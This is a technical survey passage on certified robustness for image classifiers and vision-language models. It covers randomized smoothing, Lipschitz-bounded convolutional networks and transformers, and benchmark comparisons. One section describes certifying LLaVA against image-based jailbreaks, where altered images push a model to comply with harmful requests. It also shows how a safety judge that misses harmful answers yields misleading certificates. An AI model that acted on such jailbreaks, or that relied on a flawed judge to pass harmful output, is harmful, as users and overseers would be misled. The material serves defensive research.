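A square patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 strips of width b. The patch can switch each of these strips' votes from the winning class to a rival, which cuts the lead by two, so the prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than 2(m + b − 1) votes. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, it has to lead by more than 100 votes out of 224. This guarantee is exact because the program tries every strip.

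The table gives ImageNet results for 19-pixel strips. The 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image, and the times are for 1,024 images.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified against a 32-pixel patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-Small | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-Base | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

The transformers are more accurate and faster than convolutional networks. Attention can combine the visible patches directly, while a convolutional network also has to process the masked area between and around them. A transformer can drop fully masked tokens. With 16-pixel patches, a 19-pixel strip usually touches only 28 of the 196 image tokens. Dropping the others barely affects accuracy because the position vectors preserve each remaining token's location.

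Trying only every tenth strip position reduced ViT-Base's time to 3.2 seconds, about three times that of an ordinary ViT-Base. Certified accuracy fell slightly, to 36.9%.

### The price of a certificate

The number of noisy copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label, because a finite sample can't prove a probability of 1. At 99.9% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
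|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |

This explains the zeros in Carlini and colleagues' results. With 10,000 copies and a σ of 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.8.

*Computing time.* Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on one A100 processor. At that speed, a certificate with 100,000 noisy copies takes two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, a certificate with 10,000 copies would take about four hours, or about eight minutes if the figure is really for a whole batch. Hu and colleagues note that most tests of smoothing use at most 1,000 images because of the computing time. Ordinary predictions also require a vote over noisy copies, but they need fewer copies than certificates do.

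At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be false because of unlucky sampling. Hu and colleagues consider even this risk too high for security-critical uses. Sampling more noisy copies of the input can reduce it without shrinking the certified radius, but takes more time.

If the vote is close, the program abstains because it can't prove that the top label has a probability above 1/2. With 10,000 copies, the label needs about 5,160 votes to pass. An abstention counts as a failure in tests, but a system in use needs some other way to handle the image.

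*Dimension.* The radius formula doesn't contain the number of pixels, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. When an image is enlarged from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224, each original pixel becomes 16, and averaging them reduces the noise fourfold. The larger image can therefore take four times the σ, which gives four times the radius. But the same visible change also has four times the ℓ2 length, so the larger radius doesn't protect against larger visible changes.

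Smoothing with Gaussian noise is much less useful against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 12.2 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image. With 10,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.8, almost four times the full brightness range, which would leave little of the image recognizable.

### Image-text models

CLIP maps images and text descriptions to vectors in the same space. To classify an image, it picks the description whose vector is most similar to the image's. With a fixed list of descriptions, CLIP is an ordinary classifier, so smoothing applies directly. But users can write new descriptions, and each new list defines a new classifier that needs its own certificates.

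*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) speeds up certification by treating the new classifier as a slightly changed version of one it has already certified. It estimates how often the two classifiers disagree on noisy copies of an input. When they rarely disagree, this can take fewer copies than certifying the new classifier from scratch. For example, if the old classifier gives a label with a probability of at least 0.95 and the two disagree on at most 2% of copies, the new classifier gives the same label with a probability of at least 0.93. With a σ of 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.82 to 0.74.

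Models that answer in free text are harder to certify, because noisy copies of an input may produce thousands of differently worded answers and no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that sorts the answers into a few classes. This model can label answers as harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's list of commands, or group them by meaning.

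They tested the first option on LLaVA 1.6, an open image-text model, with Gemma 2 as the judge. The prompts were harmful requests from earlier work that had used altered images to make models comply. A certificate means that, for a fixed prompt, no image change within the radius can turn the majority verdict from harmless to harmful. For at least one request, LLaVA's answers were mostly harmful even without an attack, so that request could not be certified.

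With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and half the radius with 10,000. These figures are close to the ratios expected from the limits of 1.5σ, 2.5σ and 3.2σ when votes are nearly unanimous. On four A100 processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38, while a normal answer took about 1.6. A modest guarantee is therefore practical even for a large generative model.

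Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds for the true classes if the judge's error rate is below 50%, but their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to make either kind of mistake. Suppose 70% of the answers are harmful, and the judge labels 60% of those harmless but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is then 42%, but it labels 72% of all answers harmless. The certificate would guarantee a stable verdict of "harmless" for a model that mostly gives harmful answers. The certificate is always valid for the judge's verdict, but it covers the actual content only if the judge rarely misses harmful answers.

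The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the prompt, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can edit both the image and the text. Words have no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise, and Seferis and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Larger models, longer inputs and many tasks

Larger models and longer token sequences increase the compute needed for each run but don't weaken the certificate, even though long sequences loosen most Lipschitz bounds for attention. If a larger model classifies noisy images more accurately, the certified radii grow. This is a major advantage for foundation models, the large pretrained models that people adapt to many uses.

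An encoder used for many tasks is harder to certify, because a vote works for class labels but not directly for outputs such as a depth map or a list of similar photographs. *Beyond Classification* (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and tested it under attack on data for depth estimation, image retrieval and other tasks. Such tests don't provide certificates.

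For classification tasks, the encoder can process the noisy copies once, and the stored vectors can be reused for each task's vote. However, the failure probabilities add up. If 20 tasks each have a certificate with 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 2%.

One could also certify the encoder by averaging its output vectors over the noise. If each vector has length 1, the 1/σ result implies that the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8/σ, or 1.6 for a σ of 0.5. This bound would cover every task that uses the averaged vector, but the radii could be small. For example, if the vectors for two descriptions are 0.5 apart and the image's score for one is 0.05 higher, the certified radius is 0.05 / (1.6 × 0.5), or about 0.06 before allowing for sampling error, compared with 0.61 for a 90% vote at the same noise level.

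## Why transformers trail convolutional networks

Transformers trail convolutional networks on deterministic certificates, which need a bound for every layer. The gap is easiest to see at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, where both kinds of model have results on the same datasets. Carlini and colleagues showed that transformers don't trail when the guarantee comes from random noise.

### Certified accuracy at 36/255

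Most of the convolutional results come from two designs. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* introduced LiResNet, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) enlarged it into CHORD LiResNet. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet. The first table covers models trained without generated images. "Accuracy" means accuracy on unperturbed images.

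| Model | Token mixing | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified | Tiny-ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CertViT* | L2 attention | 4 to 9 million | 75.1% | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Fixed shifts | 49 million | 71.8% | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| LiResNet, small | Convolution | 5 million | 78.7% | 64.4% | 36.3% | 29.0% |
| LiResNet | Convolution | 49 million | 81.3% | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.6% |
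| CHORD LiResNet | Convolution | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 40.2% | 26.2% |
| BRONet | Convolution | 68 to 75 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 40.2% | 29.0% |
| LipNeXt | Fixed shifts | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 41.3% | 32.0% |

The only model here with attention is the weakest. A LiResNet with 5 million parameters certifies almost twice as many CIFAR-10 images, so the attention model's small size doesn't explain its result. The same LiResNet has about a tenth as many parameters as LipShiFT and beats it on all three datasets, even though LipShiFT's dropout factor may inflate its certificates.

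LipNeXt has the best results even though it cuts images into patches like a transformer and has no learned convolution kernels, so neither feature causes the gap. LipNeXt and LipShiFT both lack attention, but LipShiFT still trails, so removing attention isn't enough to close the gap.

Differences of a few points between rows can come from training settings. Lai and colleagues trained the CHORD LiResNet models in this table, and their larger model did worse on Tiny-ImageNet than the original LiResNet.

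The second table shows models trained with additional images from a diffusion model. A dash means the papers give no result.

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified | Tiny-ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipShiFT | 49 million | 73.6% | 65.2% | 35.8% | – |
| LiResNet | 49 million | 82.1% | 70.1% | 41.5% | 33.6% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | 87.0% | 78.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% |
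| BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 49.1% | – |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 51.2% | – |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.2% | – |

CHORD LiResNet has 83 million parameters according to Lai and colleagues, not the 49 million that Menon and colleagues list. The higher figure agrees with its design, which adds eight dense layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 34 million weights, to the 49-million-parameter LiResNet. Its 78.1% against LipShiFT's 65.2% is therefore not a comparison at equal size. The original LiResNet, which has 49 million parameters like LipShiFT, leads it by 3.7 points without generated images and by 4.9 points with them.

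On ImageNet, the convolutional models and LipNeXt are close.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Adding two million generated images improved BRONet almost as much as a 23-fold increase in parameters improved LipNeXt. The best attention model on ImageNet is the ViT-T/16 from *CertViT*, with a provisional score of 21.7%.

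### How LiResNet and BRONet work

LiResNet starts with one convolution that turns the image into a 16 × 16 grid of feature vectors. On ImageNet, this convolution cuts the image into separate patches of 14 × 14 pixels, just as a vision transformer does. A stack of blocks follows. Leaving out some learned scale factors, each block computes

y = MaxMin(x + Conv(x)).

A further convolution and a dense layer then reduce the grid to a single vector, from which a linear head computes the scores.

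This block contains the linear residual convolution that LipShiFT later borrowed, and training likewise uses the EMMA loss to keep its spectral norm small. CHORD LiResNet keeps these convolutions but makes its dense layers exactly orthogonal. For a matrix A, it factors A Aᵀ into L Lᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and uses L⁻¹A, whose rows are orthonormal.

BRONet makes the convolutions orthogonal too. For a dense layer, it takes an unconstrained matrix V with fewer columns than rows and computes

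W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This is a reflection, which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. One such layer can only reflect vectors, but several in a row can also rotate them.

To make a convolution orthogonal, BRONet first applies a Fourier transform, which turns a circular convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. It makes each of these matrices a reflection and then transforms back. The formula is exact, whereas two earlier methods for orthogonal convolutions, SOC and LOT, use approximations that stop after a fixed number of steps. Lai and colleagues found that LOT could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic if training started from a common type of random weights.

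BRONet also uses a new loss. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity, so it can't have large margins on every training image. Their logit annealing loss stops spending capacity on images that already have a large margin:

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · log p.

Here p is the softmax probability of the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset from that class's score and dividing all scores by T. The factor (1 − p)^β makes the loss fall faster as p grows. With β = 2, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces ordinary cross-entropy by a factor of about 7 and this loss by a factor of about 160. In one comparison, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with cross-entropy.

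### What exact orthogonality adds

Exact orthogonality could explain LipNeXt's lead over LipShiFT, since only LipNeXt has it. Lai and colleagues tested its effect on convolutional networks by changing only the backbone convolutions in one LiResNet design. With generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.1% with LiResNet's regularized convolutions, 78.2% with SOC and 78.3% with BRONet's reflections. Three other orthogonal layers scored between 76.4% and 77.7%, but memory limits allowed only two or six of them instead of twelve, so those scores are weak evidence about the layers themselves.

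BRONet's changes each raised certified accuracy on ImageNet when added one by one. The loss raised it from 35.3% to 36.6%, length-preserving pooling to 37.1%, and the orthogonal convolutions to 37.6%. In LipNeXt, regularly returning the matrices to exact orthogonality added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

Exact orthogonality therefore seems to add about one point or less. This may be because training on certified margins already makes a network's layers nearly orthogonal, which Hu and colleagues note for several layer types that only limit the spectral norm. LipShiFT trails LipNeXt by 8 points on CIFAR-10, so orthogonality is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

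### How little slack it takes

If a network's computed bound is twice its true Lipschitz constant, every certified radius is half as large as it could be. Certified accuracy at 36/255 then drops to what a tight bound would give at 72/255. For BRONet without generated images, it would fall from 70.6% to 57.2%, or to 42.5% if the bound were three times the true constant. Over twelve blocks, an overestimate of only 6% per block is enough to double the bound, and the known bounds for attention are much looser than that.

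Training can adapt to a loose bound, but accuracy falls. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* shows this with three convolutional networks that differ only in their blocks. The ResNet has ordinary residual blocks, each with two convolutions and an activation function inside the branch. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | ResNet | LiResNet |
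|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Failed to train | 60.1% | 66.6% |

The usual bound for a residual addition is probably loose in high dimensions, where the branch's change seldom points the same way as the input's. At twelve blocks, the ResNet's certified accuracy is 6.3 points lower than LiResNet's, and its accuracy on unperturbed images is 6.4 points lower (74.0% against 80.4%). The loose bound made training constrain the whole network, so it classified fewer images correctly even without perturbation.

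This helps to explain LipShiFT's results. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is only 8.6 points below its accuracy, a smaller gap than BRONet's 11.0, but its accuracy is only 71.8%. It keeps 65.0% under AutoAttack, so even a perfect certificate couldn't raise the trained model's certified accuracy to BRONet's 70.6%. A tighter bound during training might have done so, as it helped LiResNet.

Certified accuracy depends on how easily a network trains as well as on how tight its bounds are. A linear residual block can represent exactly the same functions as a plain convolution, and their bounds are equally tight. Yet at twelve blocks, LiResNet certifies 7.1 points more than the plain convolutional network because it is easier to train. Training difficulties could also explain part of a gap this size between a transformer and a convolutional network.

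Ordinary residual additions also hurt convolutional networks, so they explain why standard transformers do badly but not why transformers do worse than a standard ResNet. Designers can also avoid most of this harm by using linear blocks, as LiResNet does, or by leaving out residual additions, as LipNeXt does.

### Attention in a convolutional training setup

An appendix to the LiResNet paper has the closest thing to a controlled test. It puts transformer blocks into the LiResNet design, with twelve blocks of width 256, and trains them for certification at 36/255. One version mixes tokens with OLSA, the attention layer from *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*. Two others use a "spatial MLP", which also lets distant tokens interact but applies the same learned mixing weights to every image.

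| Token mixing | Per-token step | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA attention | Ordinary residual MLP | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Learned fixed weights | Ordinary residual MLP | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| Learned fixed weights | Linear residual layer | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| Convolution (LiResNet) | Linear residual layer | 66.3% | 37.8% |

The appendix lists LiResNet at 66.9% and 38.3%, but those are the paper's results for width 512. The table above uses its results for width 256, which match the other rows.

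Replacing attention with fixed weights accounts for 6.0 of the 9.7 points between the first and last rows on CIFAR-10, and for 5.3 of the 9.4 points on CIFAR-100. This is the best available evidence that input-dependent mixing is the largest cause of the gap. With fixed weights, the mixing step is linear and has a tight bound, whereas a bound for attention must also cover how the weights change with the input.

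Making the per-token step linear adds 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. The last change, replacing fixed weights between all tokens with convolution, adds 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Convolution's small, shared kernels may help a network learn from 50,000 training images.

OLSA's result also shows that attention can do far better than *CertViT*'s 33.1% when training includes the certificate from the start. More than half of the gap between *CertViT* and the best convolutional models may therefore come from converting an existing network instead of training one for certification.

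This evidence still covers only one attention layer in one setup, which its designers had tuned for convolutions. They don't report the transformers' accuracy on unperturbed images, and they didn't combine attention with the linear per-token step. The result of a similar test on a different layer depended heavily on the setup. In the same paper, replacing LiResNet's convolutions with SLL, a 1-Lipschitz layer with a built-in residual addition, lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 7.4 points. When Lai and colleagues made the same replacement with a newer loss and generated images, the drop was only 1.3 points.

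### Token count and normalization

Most Lipschitz bounds for attention grow with the number of tokens n. Castin and colleagues showed that the √n growth in the bound for dot-product attention does occur in the worst case. The norm of a convolution, by contrast, hardly depends on the size of the image. LiResNet's grid has 256 positions, so with one token per position, √n would be 16. If most of that factor were slack in the bound, it would outweigh every other difference in the tables.

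But the growth with n can't explain why LipShiFT or the models with learned fixed weights trail, since their bounds don't grow with n. No one seems to have trained certified attention models that differ only in the number of tokens, so how much this growth contributes to the gap for attention models is unknown.

The lack of LayerNorm is a weak explanation for the gap. The LiResNet paper names it as another obstacle, because a certified transformer can't use LayerNorm and may train badly without it. However, LiResNet and LipNeXt have no normalization layers either. LiResNet compensates by learning a multiplier for each channel and scaling each branch down as the network gets deeper. Newhouse and colleagues also trained a text transformer without LayerNorm that matched an ordinary one, although only with a Lipschitz bound far too large for certificates.

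### Data and research effort

The certified transformer LipShiFT gained 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 from generated images, less than LiResNet (3.2), the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt (6.0) and BRONet (7.7). Although ordinary vision transformers need more training data than convolutional networks, this small gain suggests that a shortage of data isn't what limits LipShiFT. Its low accuracy is consistent with underfitting, which additional images do little to fix.

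The results are hard to compare directly because the training images differed. LiResNet used one million images from an older diffusion model, BRONet used four million from a newer one, and LipShiFT used five million from the same newer type. Better images seem to matter a lot, since CHORD LiResNet gained 8.3 points from the newer ones.

It is unclear how much generated images would help certified attention models, since none seems to have used them. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. If attention models improved at that rate, OLSA would need about four times the data to make up the 9.7 points between it and LiResNet, and the convolutional networks would also improve with more data.

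Researchers have also worked much more on convolutional networks. Brau and colleagues list ten ways to build a 1-Lipschitz layer, all for dense layers or convolutions. Without generated training images, the certified accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.3% for BCOP, an orthogonal convolution from 2019, to 70.6% for BRONet in 2025. The OLSA transformer reaches 56.6%, slightly below BCOP.

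LipShiFT's training recipe was also less developed. The model trained for 500 epochs, compared with 800 for LiResNet, and its training radius never exceeded 36/255, while LiResNet's rises to twice the test radius. These differences could account for part of the 3.7-point gap between the two models.

The evidence suggests that, in models with attention, the gap comes mainly from loose bounds on input-dependent mixing. Ordinary residual blocks and less mature training recipes probably contribute. More research could reduce the effect of all three, but the attention bound is the hardest to tighten because part of its size reflects real sensitivity to the input.

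### Possible counterexamples

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. The closest to a counterexample is the OLSA model in the LiResNet appendix, which uses attention and is certified at the standard radius of 36/255. Its certified accuracy is only 1.7 points below BCOP's but 14 points below BRONet's, and the appendix doesn't spell out how the model's bound is computed.

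LipShiFT isn't a clear counterexample either, because it doesn't use attention. Randomized smoothing certifies transformers at much larger radii, but Brau and colleagues treat it as a separate family of methods. Their statement still seems to hold for deterministic certificates of models with attention.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A more complete version of the test in the LiResNet appendix could explain much of why transformers trail convolutional networks. It would start from the same twelve-block LiResNet and compare an attention model with a convolutional model of equal size, changing one thing at a time.

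| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent mixing | Freeze each layer's attention weights at their average over the training images, then retrain the rest | Certified accuracy rises once the weights are fixed |
| Token count | Use patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide | Smaller patches hurt attention more than convolution |
| Residual blocks | Use ordinary additions, then weighted averages | The gap shrinks with weighted averages |
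| Normalization | Add CenterNorm to both models | Attention gains more than convolution |
| Data | Add no generated images, then one million, then four million | The gap shrinks as the number of images grows |
| Research effort | Try 10 training settings per model, then 100 | The gap shrinks with more tuning |

For each run, researchers should report accuracy on unperturbed images, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy, and publish the formula for the whole network's bound. They should also repeat each run from several random starts, because many of the differences in the tables are only one or two points. This would take modest compute, since each CIFAR run in the LiResNet paper used a single GPU.

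One more run would show whether loose bounds alone explain the gap. Researchers could search for the inputs to which the attention model is most sensitive and compare that sensitivity with its computed bound. If the bound were, for example, twice as large, they could train and certify LiResNet with its own bound doubled. This requires no new method, because doubling the bound has the same effect as doubling the radius to 72/255. If LiResNet then fell to the attention model's level, the next step would be to tighten the attention model's bound. If LiResNet stayed well ahead, the attention model would have to be losing accuracy for some other reason, such as the limits on its weights or the difficulty of training it.
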